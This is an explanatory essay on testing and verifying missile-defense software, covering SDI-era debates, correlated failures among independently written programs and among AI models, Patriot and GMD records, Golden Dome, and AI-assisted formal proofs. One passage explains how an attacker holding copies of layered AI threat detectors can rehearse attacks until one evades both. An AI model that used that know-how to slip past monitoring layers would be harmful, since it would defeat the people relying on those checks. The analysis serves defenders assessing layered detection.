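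Debugging records do not shorten the testing needed to show that a program is reliable. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as its programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. They estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft, and that at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

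These large figures apply to systems that act many times a second. In Butler and Finelli's table, a target that would take 1.14 million years of testing at ten inputs a second takes 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second.

A missile shield would have had to work only once. By the formula above, 98 realistic battles without a failure would give a 99 percent chance of success in the next one. To be 95 percent confident that the shield fails in fewer than 1 battle in 100, testers would need 299 battles without a failure, which a simulator could run in under a week at half an hour each. Nobody could draw those battles from the attacks that the Soviets might actually choose, as Parnas argued, and this was a bigger obstacle for SDI than the number of tests.

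### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The failure rate p in the formula depends on the inputs as well as on the program. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that no method predicts reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. An attack puts the system in an environment that differs from the test environment and that the attacker designs.

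Suppose a program mishandles one input in a million. It has a 99.7 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and if it passes, the testers will correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs. Few ordinary users would notice the fault. But an attacker who knows one of the bad inputs can send it every time, which makes the failure rate 100 percent. An attacker who doesn't know one but has a copy of the program can find one in about 17 minutes on average by trying a thousand random inputs a second.

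The even-odds rule assumes that the next t hours will resemble the last t hours. It therefore has the same weakness as McCarthy's argument about rare bugs, because a peacetime record is a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack. Failures during an attack are also no longer independent. An attacker can repeat a successful attack until somebody repairs the flaw, so thousands of failures may follow the first within minutes.

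Testing enough copies of the software for enough centuries would overcome Butler and Finelli's limit and show how often the software fails in ordinary flying. But even a hundred thousand years of such testing would put no upper limit on how often it fails when an attacker feeds it false sensor readings.

The formula can still be used if testers sample attackers instead of inputs. If 299 teams each make a serious attempt to defeat a system and all of them fail, the defender can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such teams would succeed. The conclusion covers only teams of that kind, so a test using contractors hired for two weeks does not show how the system would fare against a foreign intelligence service with a year to prepare. The teams may also share training and tools, which would make their 299 attempts much weaker evidence than 299 independent ones.

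The Eastport panel wanted SDIO to spend heavily on "red teams" that would devise attacks. This is still good advice because a single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, though an unsuccessful one proves little. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) classes red teaming as a weak form of assurance and criticizes company and government AI safety frameworks for considering only weak forms.

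### Testing battle groups one at a time

Parnas had said that nobody could test the whole shield. The Eastport Study Group agreed, but pointed out that nobody could test the whole American nuclear force either. People trusted that force because its missiles work independently, so one missile's malfunction generally does not cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can therefore apply that success rate to all missiles of that type.

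The panel's example is sound, though 20 tests are so few that the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. But if the true rate is 80 percent and the missiles hit or miss independently, we can predict without firing a salvo of 1,000 that it will almost certainly score between 760 and 840 hits.

The panel wanted to give the shield the same property. It compared the shield to an army, whose commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier, and rejected an engineering magazine's claim that the defense would have to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. It proposed battle groups of several sensor and weapon satellites flying within a few hundred kilometers of one another. Computers within a group would exchange detailed tracks about every hundredth of a second. They would send a condensed picture to higher levels,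 which might update their own picture only every second or so. The delay was acceptable because a weapon has less urgent need of information about distant events it can't reach.

Loose coordination wastes ammunition, because two satellites may fire at the same missile while another gets through. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, a loosely coordinated defense needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of targets. The panel thought the extra shots were worthwhile because engineers could test each group separately, and an error in one group would do only local damage. It held this view even though sensors and weapons would account for nearly all of the system's cost, and it warned SDIO not to save on hardware by writing cleverer software.

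Engineers would continue testing after deployment, using what the panel called in-line testing. They would send simulated data to the sensors of a battle group already in orbit, simulate the effects of its weapons, and observe how the real computers and communication links behaved. Years of such tests would reveal worn-out components, faulty updates and many timing problems. The tests would also give the system some of the regular use that OTA counted among its seven grounds for trust.

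Simulators on the ground would run many battles with different tactics and deliberately introduced faults. The panel thought that, with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse", simulation could largely, but not completely, replace traditional testing. It recommended several simulators, so that engineers could find errors by comparing them, but wanted them all to use the same models, so that similar inputs would produce similar results. Comparing such simulators will expose a coding mistake in one of them, but not a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, because every simulator will contain it.

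The plan is good engineering, and it answers part of Parnas's argument. Programs that run perfectly under light loads often fail under heavy ones because of unexpected combinations of delays. A design in which the parts rarely wait for one another has fewer such combinations. For failures that begin and stay in one group, engineers can infer the performance of the whole system from tests of the groups.

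The panel conceded that some coordination had to remain. In midcourse, the defense has to use information from many groups at once to choose which warheads to attack first, so that no single area receives more than its terminal defenses can handle. The panel considered this coordination valuable but admitted that it was "difficult to test directly", and relied on simulation instead. Decoys are also hardest to tell from warheads in midcourse, so realistic tests were least likely for the software that most needed them.

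A more serious difficulty is that groups can fail together without exchanging any data. Missiles fail largely for physical reasons that differ from one to the next, such as a bad weld or a leaking valve, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 battle groups meet a new kind of decoy, and that the designers estimate a 90 percent chance that their software will recognize it. If the groups succeed or fail independently, about 90 of them will recognize the decoy. If all 100 run the same software, there is a 90 percent chance that all of them will recognize it and a 10 percent chance that none will. The average is 90 groups in both cases, but only the shared software carries a real risk of losing the whole defense.

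Tests of separate parts also miss mistakes in the requirements, because engineers test every part against those same requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met the safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements or the analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

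To address the problem of shared software, the Eastport panel proposed that different companies build the groups with different hardware and programs, so that an error in one would be unlikely to recur in another. It recommended research on N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system takes a vote among the results, and on whether different programmers tend to make the same errors, since shared errors would count against the technique.

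### Twenty-seven programs for the same interceptor

Knight and Leveson had already run an experiment on this question, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a small program that would examine up to 100 radar echoes and decide whether an imaginary missile defense should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, all using the same carefully checked specification, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

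They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

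The failures of two programs could be strongly dependent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs. One from California failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed on the same input.

About half of all the faults involved more than one program, although the students had not copied from one another. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

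They first presented the results in July 1985, five months before the Eastport panel reported. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson acknowledged most of the experiment's limits. It covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies (though the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared). The experiment also doesn't show that using several versions is useless. Littlewood notes that experiments have consistently found some gain over a single version, but that it is hard to know how large the gain will be in a particular case.

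Littlewood also explains why programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Suppose no program fails on 90 percent of inputs, the easy ones, while each program has an even chance of failing on the other 10 percent. Each program then fails on 5 percent of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, of inputs. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5 percent of all inputs, or ten times as many. An attacker who can tell which inputs are hard will send only those and defeat both programs a quarter of the time.

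Testing can show that two programs are dependent, but for very reliable programs it can't show that they are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have a better than 90 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent, and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

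### Shared errors among AI models

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Defenders can similarly ask several AI models whether an event is a threat and compare the answers. In either case, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

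Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they frequently chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement is expected because certain models are built from others. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The agreement was also stronger among more accurate models. A defender who combines two of these models may therefore find that they make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

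A vote can even make matters worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of them, but nobody could have known in advance which model to believe. (With 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.)

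Instead of taking a majority vote, a defense could raise an alarm whenever any model detects a threat. It would then miss only the threats that every model misses, but it would raise more false alarms. If each of 15 models independently flagged 1 percent of harmless events, together they would flag about 14 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from earlier research, and questions with surprising outcomes push every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. Still, correlations this high mean that a second or third model adds little.

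None of these studies measured how well models detect attacks. A defender needs to know how often a second detector misses a threat that the first has missed, and the studies report slightly different statistics. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two of them. Error agreement is the probability that two models give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. Joint failure is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is. For detectors that answer only "threat" or "harmless", error agreement on a missed threat is always 100 percent, because there is only one wrong answer.

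When two layers of defense each miss 10 percent of attacks, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If the second layer's misses are independent of the first's, it stops 90 of those 100, and 10 attacks, or 1 percent, get through. If it misses 60 percent of what the first layer missed, 60 attacks, or 6 percent, get through. Testing each layer alone would show the same 10 percent miss rate in both cases. The joint failure rate, meaning the share of attacks missed by at least one layer that both miss, would be about 5 percent for the independent pair and about 43 percent for the dependent pair.

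The same correction applies to Ionson's 1985 calculation at MIT, which multiplied the miss rates of the layers together. In that calculation, the last layer faced 17 warheads that the earlier layers had missed, and let about one through. If it had missed 60 percent of them, about 10 would have got through.

Defenders can measure this dependence for attacks they have already seen by running every attack that one layer missed through the other. If the second layer also missed 60 of 100 such attacks, the estimated rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But this estimate applies to attackers who did not plan around both layers. An attacker who can obtain copies of both will test new attacks on them in private and use only those that get past both.

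## How later missile defenses were tested and how they performed

The United States never built the shield that Parnas and the Eastport panel argued about, but it and its allies have since used smaller missile defenses in several wars. Their records provide a test of Parnas's argument. If software becomes trustworthy mainly through use and repair, a defense should fail in unforeseen ways when conditions change and improve as programmers correct it, and its reliability against new kinds of attack should remain doubtful. The most instructive record is that of Patriot, a mobile American system that shoots at aircraft and shorter-range missiles.

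### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to arithmetic in the battery's control computer.

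When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would next appear. It processes only the radar echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate, and discards the rest. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echoes from a real missile too.

Patriot predicted where a missile would appear next from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Its clock counted tenths of a second from startup, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. The converted time therefore fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick, or roughly three thousandths of a second every hour.

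| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, Patriot's range gate had shifted by 50 percent and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

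The error had stayed hidden because Patriot's intended use kept it small. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The shift grows with both the target's speed and the system's running time. For a Mach 2 aircraft after eight hours, the figures in the table imply a shift of only about 18 meters. Tests that followed the expected operational profile would probably have shown nothing alarming, and the Army did not report an endurance test until after the war.

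Real use revealed the problem two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours of continuous operation. The data came from recorders that American commanders had declined to attach to their own batteries because they feared the recorders would shut the batteries down. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems that long, and they never used the data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

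GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on the distance between the soldiers and the programmers at Raytheon, the contractor, because the specialists who knew about the error did not expect anyone to leave the computer on for days. Both explanations fit the dates, but transport problems would not have delayed a warning that gave the 20-hour limit.

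This failure happened because the Americans had changed how they used their own system, not because Iraq did anything clever. The war also supports what Parnas said about repair. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, shutting each battery down for at least an hour or two each time. It could do this because the Scuds came over weeks rather than in a single half-hour battle.

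### Aircraft mistaken for missiles

Patriot had improved a great deal against missiles by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though its targets were also easier. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. These missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

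The same batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it without hurting anyone. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Patriot had classified one of the two lost aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In the F/A-18's case, several nearby Patriot radars had followed the same aircraft, and their pulses produced the false trajectory of a missile, known as a "ghost track". The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves also performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

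Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month of fighting, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft. That error rate, about 1 in 20,000 flights, would look excellent in a test report, but the two errors made up 2 of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, which the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The share was so high because the base rate, the share of all events that are real threats, was tiny, with one missile engagement for every 4,500 or so friendly flights. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent because it also counts the F-16 incident, making 3 of 12.

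The Board put part of the blame on the way Patriot was operated. Crews had learned to trust the software and let it work largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control. That is sensible for a war like the one in 2003, but human decisions take time, and the crew that shot down the Tornado already had only about a minute to decide. Experience from small attacks can therefore lead to settings that would work badly in a large one.

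A similar mistake had occurred earlier with Aegis, the Navy's ship defense system. On 3 July 1988, two months after OTA published its report on SDI, the crew of the Aegis warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Aegis had measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending toward them. According to *Machine Failing*, an engineer with combat experience had pressed the contractor in the 1970s to add a climb-or-descent indicator. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO reported that crews in Aegis tests could deduce the general direction, timing and type of the mock attacks.

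Caution about friendly aircraft can also be fatal. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The attack drone arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant's *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026).

### The wars of 2024 and 2025

Missile defenses have been used in combat far more often in recent years, but good public figures are scarce. Iron Dome, which Israel uses against short-range rockets, is usually claimed to stop about 80 to 90 percent of them. *Golden Dome*, a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports this only as a claim. Such percentages also depend on which missiles people count. The count of nine missiles in 2003, for example, included only those that threatened areas Patriot had orders to defend.

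Iran's two large ballistic missile attacks on Israel in 2024 were a harder test. The Missile Defense Agency develops most American missile defenses, and its director, Collins, described the attacks to the Senate in 2025 as the most complex and dense ballistic missile attacks in history. He credited Israeli and American defenses with working together to detect, track and engage the missiles.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is more reserved. Its report *Missile Defense System* covers the year to September 2025, including the 12-day war between Iran and Israel but not the 2026 war with Iran. The report credits Aegis ships and THAAD, a ground-based system that intercepts missiles late in flight, with real capability in defending Israel. It says Patriot showed "some capability" against an Iranian salvo fired at Al Udeid Air Base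 in Qatar. DOT&E published no interception rate for any of these systems, and it could not have checked one for Patriot because it has no access to the Army's performance data.

These battles are evidence against the prediction that missile-defense software will collapse in its first large attack. The 2024 attacks were new in scale, and according to official accounts the defenses held. This does not refute Parnas, because Israel's defenders had grounds for confidence that SDI would have lacked. Their systems had been tested for years. A missile that got through could kill people, but without a nuclear warhead it could not destroy the country. They also had months between attacks to make repairs. The Missile Defense Agency analyzed the fighting and used the results to improve its software, although DOT&E warned that the THAAD updates still needed proper operational testing.

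People draw opposite conclusions from this record. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, holds that the successes in Ukraine and the Middle East have proved critics of a larger homeland defense wrong. But the critics it describes predict that adversaries would respond by building more missiles, and successful interceptions do not test that prediction. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that neither Iron Dome nor the defense against Iran is evidence that a national shield would succeed. This goes a little too far, because the fighting did show that a command network can pass data between scattered radars and weapons during a real attack. The fighting is much weaker evidence that a defense could stop intercontinental warheads traveling through space among decoys.

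### Twenty tests of the homeland defense

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the nearest thing to SDI now in service, would have to deal with those warheads. It is meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles, chiefly from North Korea, by steering a "kill vehicle" into each warhead above the atmosphere. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California (American Physical Society, 2025). To meet a 2004 deadline set by President George W. Bush, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them. Most of the interceptors went into service before their design had hit a target.

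GMD has never been used in combat, so its record consists of tests. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, or 55 percent. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 hits in 19 attempts up to August 2021. A later hit, which Janes reported in December 2023, brings the agency's count to 13 in 20, or 65 percent. The two organizations evidently classify some tests differently. The agency's record also lists causes for eight failures, although 12 hits in 19 attempts leave only seven.

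The agency's totals for the other American systems are better, and all of those systems have also seen combat.

| System | Hits in tests, to August 2021 | Combat use |
|---|---|---|
| GMD | 12 of 19 | None |
| Aegis | 44 of 55 | Iranian missiles, 2024 and 2025 |
| THAAD | 16 of 16 | Iranian and Houthi missiles |
| Patriot, PAC-3 interceptor | 31 of 36 | Iraq in 2003; other Patriot use in Ukraine and Qatar |

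By the formula for failure-free tests, even a perfect record of 16 hits in 16 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For GMD, 11 hits in 20 tests would be consistent with a true success rate of about 32 to 77 percent, assuming the tests were a fair sample of real attacks.

GMD's tests did not represent the conditions of a real attack. The American Physical Society describes them as scripted and "designed for success". Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Every successful test was timed so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers used decoys, the decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and programmers had entered the difference into the interceptor's software in advance. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency has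 never tested GMD against several attacking missiles at once.

Most of the failures were mechanical. In three tests the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, and in another a support arm in the silo did not retract. The agency attributes only one failure to a software configuration. That is weak evidence that battle management would work in an attack, because a single target launched at an expected time puts hardly any load on it.

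Commanders would try to make up for misses by firing four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had an independent 55 percent chance of hitting, four would all miss only about 4 percent of the time. But if the interceptors share a design flaw, or the system cannot pick out the warhead, firing more does not help. The strategy would also use up 44 interceptors against a single missile that released a dozen convincing decoys.

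Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been so few. The Navy's Trident II missile, by contrast, flew dozens of times before deployment and still flies about five times a year. The agency also uses GMD's tests to convince adversaries that American defenses work, which gives it a reason not to make the tests harder. Engineers would learn more from a difficult test that failed, but the failure would make the defenses less convincing to adversaries.

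The Eastport panel had hoped that thorough simulation could largely replace tests of the whole system. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency was developing such a simulation but cut funding for it in fiscal 2024 and did not restore the funding the next year. Without such a simulation, according to DOT&E, nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness. DOT&E also finds that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency develops targets and computer models to represent them.

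In late 2021, the Missile Defense Agency installed a radar in Alaska intended to tell warheads from decoys, before verifying that it could trigger GMD's interceptors, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). The radar first tracked a realistic intercontinental target in a live test in June 2025, and GMD only simulated the interception.

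DOT&E says GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society expects GMD to perform poorly in battle. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because neither claims that GMD could handle a large attack or good decoys.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the current American plan, would go well beyond GMD and put interceptors in orbit, as SDI's planners wanted. President Donald Trump ordered the program in January 2025, and its first deployment is due in 2028. The projected budget is $180 billion, though some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. Its stated aim is more modest than Reagan's. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes that aim as defense against rogue attacks and "decapitation" strikes, which target a country's leadership.

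The software's task would resemble the one debated in 1985. In a large attack, each of hundreds of missiles could be within reach of many interceptors for a short time, and the software would have to assign interceptors to missiles within seconds. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in this work. The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as the threat accelerated.

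Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated and what would happen if an adversary learned what triggers the change. These questions are especially pressing for a learned model. Developers could train one on recordings from Ukraine and the Middle East, but no recording of a large intercontinental attack exists.

Golden Dome's first two large tests took place by August 2026, one of them at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. They concentrated on command and control, roughly what SDI's planners called battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the program's deputy head said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave few details. Larger tests are due over the following year if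 Congress funds them.

Starting with the software is better than designing the weapons first, which the Fletcher team warned against in 1983. But Gopalaswamy and Dant found no contract to develop or test the rules that would connect a detection to a shot. Nine companies are working on the program's command network, so Gopalaswamy and Dant seem to be distinguishing between connecting the parts and deciding what the parts should do.

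Mineiro, a former congressional staff director who also supports Golden Dome, argues in *For Golden Dome to work* that the system needs tests of all its hardware and software together, well before 2028. She cites a Mars probe that NASA lost because one computer program used imperial units and another used metric. Testing each program alone could easily miss such an error.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E, the office that would judge these tests, from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cuts could save more than $300 million a year. But in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025), Albon cited several anonymous sources who said the office had helped provoke the cuts by putting Golden Dome on its oversight list. The law still requires DOT&E to approve test plans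 for programs of this size.

DOT&E's staff cuts have had no clear effect on missile-defense testing so far. The office lists 22 test events for fiscal 2025, and its staff observed 3 of the 14 before June and 2 of the 8 afterwards. Direct observation was already rare before the cuts. The cuts may matter more for analysis, because the office has half as many people to examine a much larger system.

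Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's command system could spread to American forces overseas. Those forces could use it against real attacks, and programmers could correct it between attacks, as they did with Patriot. These corrections would improve the parts of the software used against small regional attacks more than the part that has to divide orbiting interceptors among hundreds of simultaneous launches.

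## What formal verification can prove now and what it leaves open

Programmers improved Patriot's software between attacks, but neither use nor testing can show how a defense will handle a kind of attack that nobody has tried. A mathematical proof might, since it also covers untried inputs. OTA considered proof impractical for such programs in 1988, and Parnas had thought the same. In one of his eight essays, he objected that researchers could verify only tiny programs, that the shield had no specification to prove a program against, and that people had little reason to believe a very long proof. He also thought the available methods could not deal with many computers working at once, or with equipment that the enemy had damaged. Researchers have since answered several of these objections, and in 2026 AI made proofs much easier to produce. Researchers have made much less progress on the missing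 specification.

### A small proof, step by step

Suppose a missile defense gives every incoming object a threat score, and a short program has to find the highest score in a list of n scores, a[0] to a[n−1]. The specification covers any list with at least one score. It requires the result to be at least as large as every score in the list, and to be one of those scores. This code does the job:

```
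best = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best:
        best = a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Testers could try millions of lists and still leave most possible lists untried. A proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that "best" is the largest of the first i scores. When the loop starts, i is 1 and "best" is a[0], so the invariant holds. Each pass compares "best" with the next score, keeps the larger, and adds one to i, so if the invariant held before the pass, it holds afterwards. The loop must end, because i grows until it reaches n. At that point "best" is the largest of all n scores, as the specification requires.

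An engineer, or now an AI, writes the steps of a proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Finding an invariant for a complicated program can take great ingenuity, but checking the proof is mechanical.

The same example shows how a specification can fail. If it required only a result at least as large as every score, a program that always answered "one billion" would satisfy it for any list of smaller scores, and the checker would accept a proof that it did. Even the full specification doesn't guarantee that the highest score belongs to the most dangerous object. If a decoy fools the sensors and gets the highest score, the proved program will pick the decoy.

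### From 500 lines to 123 libraries

In 1985, by Parnas's account, a 500-line program was considered large for verification. The best-known advance since then is the verification of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program may use. Its developers in Australia announced the main proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 10 million lines the Fletcher team expected for SDI would have taken about 23,000 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a larger program interact in more ways.

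The seL4 proof shows that the C code behaves as its specification requires on every input, which rules out crashes and writing to the wrong part of memory. Later proofs showed, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C code and that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. These proofs all assume that the hardware works as its manual describes and that certain startup code is correct. They do not rule out leaks through timing, which became important in 2018 when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program work out another's secrets by timing its own operations.

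DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also had its red team attack the kernel. The team was given control of one program on an unmanned helicopter's computer and tried to break into the rest of the system, but seL4 confined the team to that program. The failed attack is weak evidence on its own, but it was consistent with a proof that also covered attacks the team had not thought of.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, offer a more systematic comparison. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler dating from 2005, among the landmarks of verification. Its main theorem guarantees that the translation preserves the meaning of the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers by generating random C programs, translating each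 with several compilers, and comparing the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The few in CompCert were all in parts that its developers had not proved correct. In about six years of computer time, the tests found no case in which the proved parts produced wrong code.

Until recently, few projects had the resources for such a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work that changes this. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had the AI model Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that finds bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has small test programs for fuzzing, and Claude's task was to prove that these programs could not crash on any input,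 including those that no fuzzer had tried.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Claude also had to fix crashes in some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

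The guarantee covers programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, and most phones use ARM, so the machine code people run differs from the code Claude verified. A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing. Still, the guarantee rules out the kind of errors that attackers have long exploited. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 percent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for some of their own products, but the figure is probably too high for software in general, much of which is written in languages that prevent such errors.

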